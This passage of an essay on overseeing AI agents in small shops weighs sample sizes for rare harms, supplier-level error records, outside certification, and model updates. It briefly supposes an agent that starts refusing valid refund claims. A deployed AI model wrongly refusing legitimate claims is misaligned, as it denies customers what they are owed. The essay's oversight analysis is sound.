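The owner can supply some of what is missing by limiting the domain, checking a sample of refusals, and arranging for someone to be on call. But she can't create a regulator, and she will struggle to measure rare harms because one shop produces too little data.

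Suppose she wants evidence that fewer than one weekly roster in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. She would need about 3,000 rosters without one to be reasonably confident, because if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious injuries in 3,000 rosters would be about 5% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). At one roster a week, collecting that many would take almost 58 years. A chain of thirty shops would need 100 weeks, and a supplier with 3,000 similar shops could collect them in one week.

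A large supplier could therefore get much closer to Waymo's position than a single shop could. It could run the same agent for thousands of shops, publish its error rate, employ people to handle difficult cases, and pay for mistakes out of its fees, which would be a big change from today's terms of service. An outside body could certify the agent to handle refunds and withdraw the certificate if the agent started refusing valid claims, as California withdrew permission for freeway driving.

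Combined records have limits too. Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. A shop agent changes whenever its supplier installs a new model, and each shop's agent accumulates its own notes. A week of safe rosters in 3,000 shops is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it has had a year to record that one employee always accepts extra shifts. We also can't compare the agents' record with a good figure for human managers, because nobody counts injuries per thousand handwritten rosters.

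These problems are manageable for refunds, because a supplier could test new versions on old cases and most mistakes would cost a shop or a customer less than $100. They are harder to manage for dismissals, because even the records of thousands of shops can't show which dismissals were right.
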